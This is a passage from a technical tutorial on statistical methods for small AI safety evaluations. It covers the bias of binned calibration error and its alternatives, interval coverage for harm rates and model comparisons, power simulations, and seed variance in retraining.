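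Whether to correct at all depends on the decision. If the developer will release the model only when all ten tests succeed, no correction is necessary. A model with even one capability above the threshold would have to pass that capability's own test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. But safe models are blocked more often than they would be with a single test, because they have ten chances to fail. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns against strict corrections for a different kind of study, in which researchers start by assuming that an AI system gives people no extra ability to cause harm and look for evidence that it does. There, a Bonferroni correction makes a real danger harder to detect, so the framework recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected results.

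## Theory: the bias of binned calibration error

The developer in the running example also needs to know whether the safety classifier deserves its 80% confidence. To check, the developer compares its labels with the experts' and counts a label as correct when the two agree. Let c be the classifier's confidence in a label, and let a(c) be the share of correct labels among a very large number that all have confidence c. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if a(c) equals c at every confidence it reports. Its true calibration error is the average distance between the two:

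true calibration error = E|c − a(c)|

The E stands for the average over all the labels the classifier would give to responses of this kind.

A small test can't measure a(c) directly. If only one label in 100 has a confidence of 0.83, the share correct at 0.83 will be either 0% or 100%. Researchers therefore group labels with similar confidence into bins and compare averages. Suppose bin b holds n_b of the n labels, their average confidence is conf_b, and a share acc_b of them is correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

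ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

The most popular version of expected calibration error (ECE) uses 15 bins of equal width, as Roelofs, Cain and colleagues note in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022). They prefer "estimated" to "expected" in the name, because researchers calculate ECE from a sample and it can differ a good deal from the true error.

### A calculation by hand

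Suppose the classifier labels ten responses with an average confidence of 0.80, and seven of the labels are correct. The table groups the responses by confidence into bins of width 0.2. The two lowest bins are empty.

| Bin | Confidence of correct labels | Confidence of wrong labels | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | none | 0.56 | 0.560 | 0.00 | 0.560 | 0.056 |
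| 0.6–0.8 | 0.64, 0.72, 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.725 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.84, 0.86, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.908 | 0.80 | 0.108 | 0.054 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12. Nearly half of that comes from one wrong label that is alone in its bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that cautious users may prefer the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, but here that is 0.56 and depends entirely on the same label.

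The same ten labels give an ECE of 0.10 with a single bin, 0.19 with five bins of two labels each, and 0.35 with ten bins of one label each. Splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it. Part of the rise may be real miscalibration that the wider bin averaged away, and part is chance.

### Gaps that cancel within a bin

Suppose a classifier gives half its labels a confidence of 0.82 and the other half 0.92. In the long run, 75% of the first half and 99% of the second half are correct. It is overconfident by 7 points on the first half and underconfident by 7 points on the second, so its true calibration error is 0.07. But if both confidences fall in the same bin, the average confidence and the share correct are both 0.87, so the ECE would be zero even with unlimited data.

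With unlimited data, the binned error can be lower than the true error but not higher, because in any bin the absolute value of the average gap is at most the average of the absolute gaps. Kumar, Liang and Ma prove this in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019). They also construct, for any choice of bins and any classifier whose confidence varies continuously, a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In this case, the classifier overestimates its accuracy in half of each bin and underestimates it in the other half, so the gaps cancel. Real classifiers are unlikely to behave this way, but no data set can rule it out without an assumption about how smoothly a(c) changes.

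### Chance gaps that count as error

With few labels, ECE is usually too high instead. Take a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences are all near p, but vary enough to fill B bins with n/B labels each. In each bin, the share correct varies by chance around p with a standard deviation of:

√(p(1 − p) × B/n)

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so a bin that happens to come out too high can't offset one that comes out too low. If the share correct is approximately normally distributed, the average absolute gap is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Every bin has the same expected gap, so averaging over the bins leaves it unchanged:

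expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)B/n)

For confidence near 0.8 and 100 labels, this bias is about 0.07 with 5 bins, 0.10 with 10 and 0.12 with 15. With 1,000 labels and 10 bins, it is about 0.03. The normal approximation is close even with only seven to twenty labels per bin. Exact binomial calculations for the three cases with 100 labels give 0.070, 0.097 and 0.127.

So if the developer tests the classifier on model A's 100 responses with ten bins and gets an ECE of 0.10, that equals the average score of a perfectly calibrated classifier, which would score between 0.05 and 0.15 about 95% of the time.

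The bias shrinks as the true error grows, because chance rarely reverses the sign of a large gap between confidence and accuracy. The next table shows the expected ECE for ten equal bins, each with 80% of labels correct and the classifier's confidence off by the same amount.

| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE, 100 labels | Expected ECE, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
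| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

With 100 labels, a perfectly calibrated classifier and one that is off by 5 points have nearly the same expected ECE. Roelofs and colleagues call it paradoxical that the bias is most severe for perfectly calibrated models. ECE is therefore least informative about well-calibrated classifiers, which are the ones a developer would want to certify.

### Why raw ECE can't compare tests of different sizes

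Suppose one team tests a perfectly calibrated classifier on 100 expert labels, and another tests a classifier that is miscalibrated by 5 percentage points on 1,000 labels. With ten bins, the first team can expect an ECE of 0.10 and the second 0.05, so the classifier with worse calibration gets half the ECE. A team that collects more labels will usually report a lower ECE even if its classifier is no better calibrated.

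Using the same number of labels and bins removes most of this problem, but the bias also depends on accuracy. With 100 labels and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidence near 0.95 would have an ECE of about 0.06, compared with 0.10 for one with confidence near 0.8. A developer can simulate the right baseline by randomly marking each prediction correct with a probability equal to its stated confidence, calculating the ECE, and repeating this a few thousand times. An observed ECE well above the simulated ones is evidence of miscalibration.

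### Which bins, and how many

Equal-width bins span equal ranges of confidence, such as 0.7–0.8 and 0.8–0.9. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of labels, so their boundaries depend on the data. The two types can give very different scores when confidences bunch together. If all of a classifier's confidences lie between 0.75 and 0.85, ten equal-width bins leave eight empty. With 100 labels split evenly between the other two, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE of about 0.045. Ten equal-mass bins on the same labels would raise it to 0.10. If a paper reports "ten bins" without the type, readers therefore have little basis for judging how much of the score is due to chance.

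Neither equal-width nor equal-mass bins are always better. Having only two occupied bins reduces chance error but lets more real gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel. Equal-mass bins avoid nearly empty bins like the lowest one in the hand calculation, and Roelofs and colleagues found them less biased in simulations. They are harder to use when a language model reports exactly 80% confidence for half its labels, because the boundaries then split identical confidences arbitrarily.

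Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, work out how the number of bins should grow with the number of labels. They assume that a(c) changes by at most L times any change in confidence. For equal-width bins, the expected distance between ECE and the true error is then at most:

(1 + L)/B + √(2B × ln 2/n)

The first term bounds the error from gaps that cancel within a bin, which falls as bins get narrower. The second bounds the error from chance, which rises as the number of labels per bin falls. The sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to n^(1/3). Their experiments use n^(1/3) itself, rounded down, which gives 4 bins for 100 labels, 10 for 1,000 and 21 for 10,000. Equal-mass bins have a more complicated bound with the same growth rate.

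With the best number of bins, the bound falls in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many to halve the standard error of a harm rate. Futami and Fujisawa show that their bound for binning doesn't improve even if a(c) is very smooth, because treating all the confidences in a bin as equal introduces an error of order 1/B.

These are worst-case results. For 100 labels and L = 1, the bound never falls below 0.57, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The 1/B term is also larger than necessary for many classifiers, since no gaps cancel in a bin where the classifier is overconfident throughout. The n^(1/3) rule is a reasonable guide to how the number of bins should grow with n, but it doesn't give the best number for a particular test.

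### Correcting the squared error

Chance error is easier to remove if the gaps are squared. The squared calibration error is the average of (c − a(c))². If p_b is the true share correct in bin b, the expected squared gap is:

(conf_b − p_b)² + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b

The second term is just the variance of the observed share correct. Researchers don't know p_b, but acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that variance. Subtracting it in each bin gives the debiased estimator:

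Σ (n_b/n) × [(conf_b − acc_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1)]

In the hand calculation, subtracting the top bin's correction of 0.8 × 0.2/4, or 0.040, from its squared gap of 0.012 leaves −0.028. Subtracting the middle bin's correction of 0.063 from its squared gap of 0.001 leaves −0.062. The lowest bin has only one label, so its variance can't be estimated, and its squared gap of 0.314 is left uncorrected. The weighted sum is −0.008. Without the corrections it would be 0.037, the square of 0.19. The ten labels therefore contain no evidence of miscalibration beyond what chance would produce.

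A true squared error can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of it must be able to fall below zero. Rounding negative estimates up to zero brings back some of the upward bias.

The correction comes from weather forecasting. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard method overstates how far forecast probabilities are from observed frequencies. They proposed a version with smaller biases and proved that no version is unbiased. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) had warned that the standard calculation is misleading and recommended better estimators. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gave the corrected formulas, including the rule for bins with one label, and added error bars.

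Kumar and colleagues showed that estimating the squared calibration error to within half its true value requires a number of labels that grows roughly in proportion to B for the uncorrected estimator and √B for the debiased one. Going from 10 bins to 100 therefore takes about ten times as many labels without the correction and about three times as many with it. The estimators differ because every bin adds a positive bias of order 1/n to the uncorrected estimate, for a total of order B/n. After the correction, the remaining errors are positive in some bins and negative in others, so they partly cancel and their sum grows only with √B.

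Kumar and colleagues prove this for classifiers that report only one confidence per bin, provided each bin holds a reasonable share of the labels, which equal-mass bins nearly guarantee. If confidences vary within a bin, real gaps between confidence and accuracy can still cancel, and the correction does not prevent this.

They also propose a correction for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, but call it a heuristic. The correction adds simulated chance variation to the observed share correct in each bin, measures how much ECE rises on average, and subtracts that rise from the original score. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the normal approximation implies that it removes only about 41% of the bias, so an expected ECE of 0.10 would fall to about 0.06.

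Even with a perfect bias correction, an estimate from 100 labels is noisy. With ten bins and confidence near 0.8, the debiased squared calibration error of a perfectly calibrated classifier exceeds 0.013 about 5% of the time. That threshold corresponds to a calibration error of about 0.12, so smaller errors will often go undetected.

A developer with so few labels may learn more by using a single bin. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove a lower bound on the true calibration error that combines a classifier's confidence in its wrong predictions with its lack of confidence in its correct ones. This bound simplifies to the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, which is ECE with one bin. With 100 labels and 80% accuracy, the standard error of this difference is about 4 points, so a test has 80% power to detect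 a uniform gap of about 11 points, but it would miss the classifier whose 7-point gaps cancel when averaged.

### A confidence interval for the squared error

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, start from nearly the same estimator. Each label has a residual of 1 − c if it is correct and −c if it is wrong. They multiply the two residuals in each pair of different labels in a bin and average the products. Chance errors in two independent labels are unrelated, so the average product estimates the squared gap without the extra variance. If all the labels in a bin have the same confidence, the result is identical to the debiased formula.

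The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, fails here because the estimator behaves differently when calibration is perfect. Sun and colleagues give a simpler example, estimating the square of a mean by squaring a sample average. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the true mean is zero and 1/√n otherwise, so one formula for the standard error can't cover both cases.

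Their method calculates both variances, builds an interval from the one for miscalibrated classifiers, and adjusts the interval to exclude negative values. It then includes zero in the interval if the estimate is small enough for a perfectly calibrated classifier to have produced it by chance. Taking square roots converts the result to the scale of ordinary calibration error. The theory requires many labels, and enough bins to limit how much gaps cancel within each bin, but not so many that bins are nearly empty. With 100 simulated labels, the intervals still had about the intended coverage.

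Many studies instead use the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the score each time. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely when the calibration error is small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap gave a 90% interval of 3.0–11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, whereas their method gave 0–8.3%.

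They suggest that a model provider can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one if the interval for its calibration error touches zero. This argument is weak because a very small test will nearly always produce such an interval. The upper end of the interval is more useful, and for the Alzheimer's model it is 8 points.

Absolute calibration error is harder to analyze because the absolute value has a kink at zero, and the standard derivations need a smooth function. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) replaces the kink with a smooth curve and obtains confidence intervals that are valid for large samples.

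### V-ECE: estimating the error without bins

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins by treating calibration error as room for improvement. If someone could replace each confidence with the true share correct, the classifier's average score would improve, and with a suitable scoring rule the size of the improvement equals the calibration error. For absolute error, the procedure is:

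1. Divide the labels into five groups.
2. Use four groups to fit a recalibration function, which predicts the share correct from the confidence alone.
3. For each label in the fifth group, check whether this prediction is below or above the classifier's confidence. If it is below, the classifier is probably overconfident there, and the label scores c − y, where y is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. If it is above, the label scores y − c.
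4. Repeat with each group held out in turn and average the scores.

Suppose the classifier reports 0.8, only 70% of the labels it gives at that confidence are correct, and the recalibration function predicts overconfidence. Correct labels score −0.2 and wrong ones score 0.8, so the average is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.10, which is the true gap. If the function had predicted underconfidence, the average would be −0.10. The expected estimate can fall below the true error but never exceed it, and for a perfectly calibrated classifier it is zero whatever the function predicts. ECE can exceed the true error on average because it uses the same labels to find the gaps and to measure them.

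For absolute error, the recalibration function only has to identify whether confidence is too high or too low, so even a crude one can work well, whereas for squared error it has to predict the actual share of predictions that are correct. The same scores also show how much of the error is overconfidence and how much is underconfidence. For a safety classifier, overconfidence in a "safe" label is usually more dangerous.

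V-ECE is a lower bound only on average, so a single estimate can be too high. At a confidence of 0.8, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 labels. Berta and colleagues also round negative totals up to zero, which reintroduces a small upward bias. Their smallest test set had 915 labels, far more than most expert-labelled safety sets. They prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting, so a researcher has to choose which kind of bias to accept.

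### Smooth and kernel measures

Kernel methods replace bins with a moving average. To estimate the share correct at a confidence of 0.83, they average all the labels, giving more weight to those with confidence close to 0.83. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall off, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of bins. A narrow bandwidth makes random variation look like calibration error, while a wide one lets real gaps cancel. SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, selects the bandwidth automatically.

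SmoothECE also addresses a problem with true calibration error, which can change greatly when confidences barely move. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated because it gives every label a confidence of 0.800 and 80% are correct. If the confidence rises to 0.801 for the correct labels and falls to 0.799 for the wrong ones, the true calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.32, because every label at 0.801 is correct and every label at 0.799 is wrong. SmoothECE is instead consistent with the distance from calibration, which is how far the confidences would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. In this example, that distance is at most 0.001.

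SmoothECE is therefore a different measure from ECE, not a more accurate version of it, and the two should not share a column in a comparison. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses ECE with ten equal-width bins for its main results and reports equal-mass bins and SmoothECE as separate checks, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the measure.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is a label's confidence and y is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is not. It needs no bins or bandwidth, and because it is an average over labels, it is unbiased and has the usual standard error of a mean. For the ten labels in the hand calculation, it is 0.204. Giving every label a confidence of 0.70, the overall share correct, would score 0.210, so the varied confidences were hardly more informative than a constant.

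A weakness of the Brier score, where lower is better, is that it mixes calibration with the ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. One that is right 95% of the time and also always reports 80% is off by 15 percentage points but scores 0.07. A developer who chose by Brier score would therefore pick the second classifier for its accuracy, even though its confidence is less trustworthy.

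Forecasters separate the two by splitting the score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much the true share correct varies across confidences, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share correct. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives reliability and resolution as differences between Brier scores. Reliability is the score of the original confidences minus the score after recalibration, and resolution is the score of a constant forecast minus the score after recalibration. Both require estimating the share correct at each confidence, so the problems with binning and small samples apply here too.

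Good calibration alone would not be enough for the developer. Wenger and colleagues point out that a classifier that always reports 50% on evenly split data is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. In the running example, experts judged 188 of the 200 responses harmless. A classifier that labelled every response safe with 94% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on this set, with a Brier score of 0.056, but would miss all 12 harmful responses.

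## Simulations in which the true answer is known

Many of the formulas so far are approximations that can fail with only 100 labels. In a real evaluation, nobody can check whether an interval contains the model's true harm rate, because that rate is unknown. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true rate, generates thousands of evaluations from it, and calculates an interval from each one. Coverage is then the share of intervals that contain the chosen rate.

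### Intervals for one model

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each they generated 200 data sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They compared the textbook interval, which assumes that the average score is normally distributed, with the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, the bootstrap, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. When they repeated the experiment with other seeds, coverage changed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

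With 100 items, the 95% textbook intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. For the same set-up, a direct calculation gives coverage of only about 77% with ten items and 50% with three. In the simulations, the bootstrap intervals also fell well short of 95% coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

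The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all possible accuracies, and the textbook interval is worst near 0% and 100%. Safety evaluations usually measure rates near zero. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 2% and experts label 100 responses. In 13% of such evaluations, they find no harm and the textbook interval has zero width. In another 73%, they find one to three harmful responses and the interval extends below zero. When experts find no harm, the bootstrap interval also has zero width, because resampling 100 acceptable responses always gives 100 acceptable responses. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) reports the same problem for intervals based on Student's t-distribution. The Wilson interval for no harmful responses out of 100 runs from 0% to 3.7%.

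For a single harm rate, coverage can be calculated exactly by adding up binomial probabilities. The table does this for 100 independent prompts.

| True harm rate | Chance of a zero-width textbook interval | Textbook coverage | Wilson coverage | Clopper–Pearson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 2% | 13% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| 4% | 1.7% | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| 8% | 0.02% | 90% | 96% | 98% |

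The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior has the same coverage as the Wilson interval at all four rates. Neither guarantees 95% coverage at every rate, but the direction of the errors also matters. At a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval misses only when there are three or more harmful responses, and it then lies entirely above the true rate. Almost all of the textbook interval's misses occur when there are no harmful responses, and it then lies below the true rate.

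### Related prompts

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated benchmarks in which questions were grouped into tasks, and each task's true accuracy varied around the model's overall accuracy. With few questions, the textbook interval had poor coverage even with the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends. Only a Bayesian model that included the task structure had the right coverage at every benchmark size, and Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made frequentist alternative.

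Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, adapts a confidence interval from survey statistics. It uses the Wilson formula but replaces the number of prompts with the effective sample size multiplied by (1.96/t)². The value t replaces 1.96 when there are few families, because a few families give a poor estimate of how much families differ.

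For example, 300 prompts in 30 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within families, have an effective sample size of 158. Using the t critical value for 30 families, 2.045, reduces this further to 145. If experts label 12 of the 300 responses as harmful, the unadjusted Wilson interval is 2.3–6.9% and the adjusted one is 1.8–8.6%.

Anglin tested the method on simulated texts written by 5 to 50 people, with an average classifier accuracy of 90% and a correlation of about 0.1. The Agresti–Coull interval, which is similar to the Wilson interval, adds two successes and two failures to the data before applying the textbook formula. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, its coverage was 93.0% using the effective sample size alone and 94.7% after multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96/t)².

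Coverage can be far worse if the analysis ignores a source of variation. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated evaluations of AI agents that operate computers, using success rates and noise levels based on real evaluations. When the bootstrap resampled only repeated attempts at the same tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling the environment configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and resampling the scenarios too raised it to 95%.

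### Comparing two models

For two models tested on separate prompts, the textbook interval for the difference again contained the true value far less often than its stated level in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing several thousand plausible harm rates for each model from its Bayesian posterior, subtracting them in pairs, and taking the middle 95% of the differences. The same draws give the probability that one model is safer. In the running example, model A gave 8 harmful responses out of 100 and model B gave 4, so with uniform priors the probability that model B has the lower harm rate is 87%. This calculation does not account for both models having answered the same prompts, and the result applies only to these two models, not to the recipes.

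Intervals for paired prompts can mislead even more. In the most favourable case for recipe B, where model A also failed all four prompts that model B failed, the textbook paired interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. The interval excludes zero, so the developer would call the improvement significant, even though equally safe models would produce a split this uneven one time in eight.

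Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Bonett–Price interval for this case. The method adds two imaginary prompts to the data, one on which only A fails and one on which only B fails, and then applies the usual formula. In the example, the interval runs from −0.7 to 8.6 points, which includes zero. Arawjo tested intervals for fewer than 100 items on both synthetic data and random subsets of real benchmark results. On paired right-or-wrong scores, no version of the bootstrap reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items.

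Bowyer and colleagues recommended a Bayesian method for paired data. In their simulations, every non-Bayesian method they tried had poor coverage in small samples, but they did not try Bonett–Price. Arawjo found that Bonett–Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method, fewer false positives and a much shorter running time. The Bayesian method also performs worse beyond about 125 items, probably because it draws 10,000 guesses from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer guesses fit well as the amount of data grows.

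### Recall and F1

Researchers who test a safety classifier often report its recall, the share of harmful responses that it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. It isn't an average over responses, so the textbook formula for a confidence interval doesn't apply directly, and researchers often use the bootstrap instead. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than stated, while Bayesian intervals had close to the stated coverage.

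In their simulated data, about half of the items were positive on average. Anglin used a more realistic 10%, and with 30–100 texts the bootstrap's coverage rarely reached even 90%. Coverage nearly always rose to 95% when, before resampling, Anglin added one imaginary case to each of the four possible outcomes (harmful and flagged, harmful and missed, harmless and flagged, harmless and passed). Bowyer and colleagues' uniform prior has almost the same effect, because it also adds one to each count.

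No method can make up for having too few harmful responses. According to Anglin, with the Agresti–Coull interval, measuring a recall of about 90% to within 10 points takes 40 positive cases. At the running example's rate of 12 harmful responses in 200, the developer would need about 670 expert labels to find that many.

### Which interval to use

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, perform no worse with large samples and perform much better with small ones. They deliberately don't name a threshold for how many items are enough, because they argue that it depends on the context and nobody can say in advance. The table above supports them, since 100 prompts give 91% coverage at a true harm rate of 4% and 63% at a rate of 1%.

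A second objection is that Bayesian intervals depend on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues kept their uniform prior but generated data from models whose true accuracies clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%. For a single model, the Bayesian intervals became too wide, but the excess width shrank quickly as the data grew. Across all their settings, the Bayesian intervals' coverage generally stayed at or above that of the textbook intervals. They also tested fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%, but none of these tests is as extreme as a harm rate of 1%, where the prior matters most. A report should therefore always name the prior.

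Together, these simulations support the following choices for small evaluations.

| Quantity | Interval | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| One harm rate, unrelated prompts | Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior | Bowyer and colleagues; Arawjo for Wilson |
| One harm rate, related prompts | Wilson or Agresti–Coull with the reduced effective sample size | Anglin |
| Difference between models, separate prompts | Bayesian | Bowyer and colleagues |
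| Difference between models, same prompts | Bonett–Price | Arawjo |
| F1 | Bayesian, or bootstrap with one case added to each outcome | Bowyer and colleagues; Anglin |

The Clopper–Pearson interval is a reasonable choice for a single harm rate if a developer needs guaranteed coverage and can accept a wider interval. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Simulating a study before running it

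Researchers can also use simulation to calculate power when no simple formula fits their design. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, set out a general procedure for language research. The researcher assumes a true effect, then many times over generates a data set of the planned size and runs the planned significance test on it. Power is the share of repetitions with a significant result in the right direction. If 65% of people prefer one of two chatbots, a study with 100 people has over 80% power, but one with 25 has about 30%.

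They applied this to studies in which people rate text on a scale, and they included differences between raters because treating all raters as identical could overstate power. The most common design at a major 2019 conference was three raters and 100 items. With the variation found in most of their data sets, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale required at least ten raters per item.

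In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) studied false positives in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They compared two sets of five training runs, each run with a different seed, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031) even though both sets used the same algorithm. To find out how often this happens, they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and tested for a difference. With five seeds per group, the bootstrap found a false difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rate for Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, was only slightly above 5%. Unlike the other simulations, this design uses real data, yet the true difference is still known to be zero.

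Colas and colleagues also warn against planning a study from a small pilot, because the standard deviation of five runs is often too low. In their example, a plausible underestimate leads a researcher to use 7 seeds when the study needs 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives more recent figures for language models trained with reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. If harm rates varied as much between seeds, detecting the 4-point gap between recipes A and B would take 25 runs of each recipe by the same formula, and the developer has one run of each.

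### Testing calibration error against a known truth

Roelofs and colleagues use simulations to measure the bias of ECE. They choose how a classifier's confidences are distributed and what share of predictions is correct at each confidence, which fixes the true calibration error. They then generate many data sets, calculate ECE on each, and subtract the true error from the average. They define ECE as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

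In the main demonstration by Roelofs and colleagues, the simulated classifier is perfectly calibrated, and its confidences follow the same distribution as those of a real image classifier. They measured its ECE on 200 examples with 15 equal-width bins, repeated this a million times, and consistently got values well above zero. If the confidences were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, ECE measured this way would be about 11% by chance alone. They also found that with 200 examples, a measured ECE of 12% could mean a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

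They propose the sweep estimator, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It assumes that a classifier's more confident predictions are correct at least as often as its less confident ones, so any drop in accuracy from one bin to the next must be due to chance. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until a bin has lower accuracy than the bin just below it in confidence. It then uses the last number of bins that produced no drop.

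For the ten labels in the earlier hand calculation, two bins of five are 60% and 80% correct, so the sweep continues. Bins of four, three and three are 50%, 100% and 67% correct, so the sweep stops and uses two bins. The ECE is 0.10, compared with 0.35 when each label had its own bin.

Roelofs and colleagues then tested whether a better estimator leads to a better choice of recalibration method. Recalibration adjusts a classifier's confidences after training. Of the three methods they considered, histogram binning replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions in its bin, isotonic regression fits a rising step curve, and temperature scaling adjusts all the confidences with a single number. For each of ten image classifiers, they checked whether the method with the lowest estimated ECE was the best one. It was for 3 of the 10 classifiers when they used standard ECE, and for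 7 when they used the sweep estimator.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two estimators differed on only four classifiers. The sweep did better on all four, but if the estimators were equally good, one or the other would do so one time in eight. The "right" method was also an estimate, based on smooth curves the researchers fitted to the real data.

The best estimator also depends on how well calibrated the classifier is. With realistic calibration errors, the sweep estimator had the least bias overall. For perfectly calibrated classifiers, the debiased estimator did better, partly because the sweep used too many bins. Both still need many examples. Roelofs and colleagues found that detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and that with fewer than 500, as in the running example with its 200 labels, only an error above 10% could be detected reliably.

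### Whether real evaluations resemble the simulated ones

A simulation shows how a method performs on the data the experimenter chose to generate, and the results can be very different on other data. For example, a kernel estimator of calibration error worked well in the paper that proposed it, which simulated data from simple bell-shaped distributions. When Roelofs and colleagues used distributions fitted to real image classifiers, the estimator had a much larger bias than any other method they tested.

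The simulations of related prompts assume very different correlations between questions from the same task, about 0.6 on average in Bowyer and colleagues' model and about 0.1 in Anglin's. Real safety benchmarks could resemble either, and a method that works at 0.1 may not work at 0.6. Bowyer and colleagues also assume that every label is correct, so their coverage figures don't account for differences between experts.

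Researchers can reduce this problem by building simulations from real data. Roelofs and colleagues checked their fitted curves by comparing the ECE of simulated and real data for all ten classifiers, and found differences of 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. The simulations are therefore accurate enough to compare estimators with large biases, but not estimators that differ by only a point or two. Berta and colleagues keep a real classifier's confidences and generate only new labels, using a fitted curve that gives the share of correct predictions at each confidence. The true calibration error of the new data is then known exactly, but it is realistic only if the fitted curve is realistic.

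Researchers can also treat a large real data set as the truth and draw small samples from it. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) did this with 10,000 images and found that a kernel estimator came close to its full-data value with a few hundred. This shows that the estimator is stable as the sample shrinks, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the value from all 10,000 images is also an estimate.

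*Scoring What Matters* states that its simulated coverage does not establish coverage for real models. Poor coverage in a simulation is more informative. If an interval fails even when the prompts are independent and every label is correct, there is little reason to trust it on messier data.

Simulation also can't show whether its inputs are realistic. The calculation of 25 runs per recipe assumes that harm rates have a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, and the only way to check this is to train the same model many times.

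## Experiments that retrain the same model with different seeds

Researchers have retrained models many times to measure seed variance. They have mostly used small models, because each extra run takes as much compute as the first.

### What a seed changes

A common fine-tuning method called LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, some of which start at random values set by the seed. The seed also sets the order of the training examples. Each batch changes the weights slightly, and the size and direction of the change depend on the weights left by earlier batches, so small chance differences early in a run can persist or grow.

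Two runs can reach the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and still behave differently on other inputs. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the data do not determine which one a run reaches. For example, fine-tuning on cooking questions gives a model no feedback on how it would answer a request for a poison, so two runs that learn to answer the cooking questions equally well can respond to that request differently.

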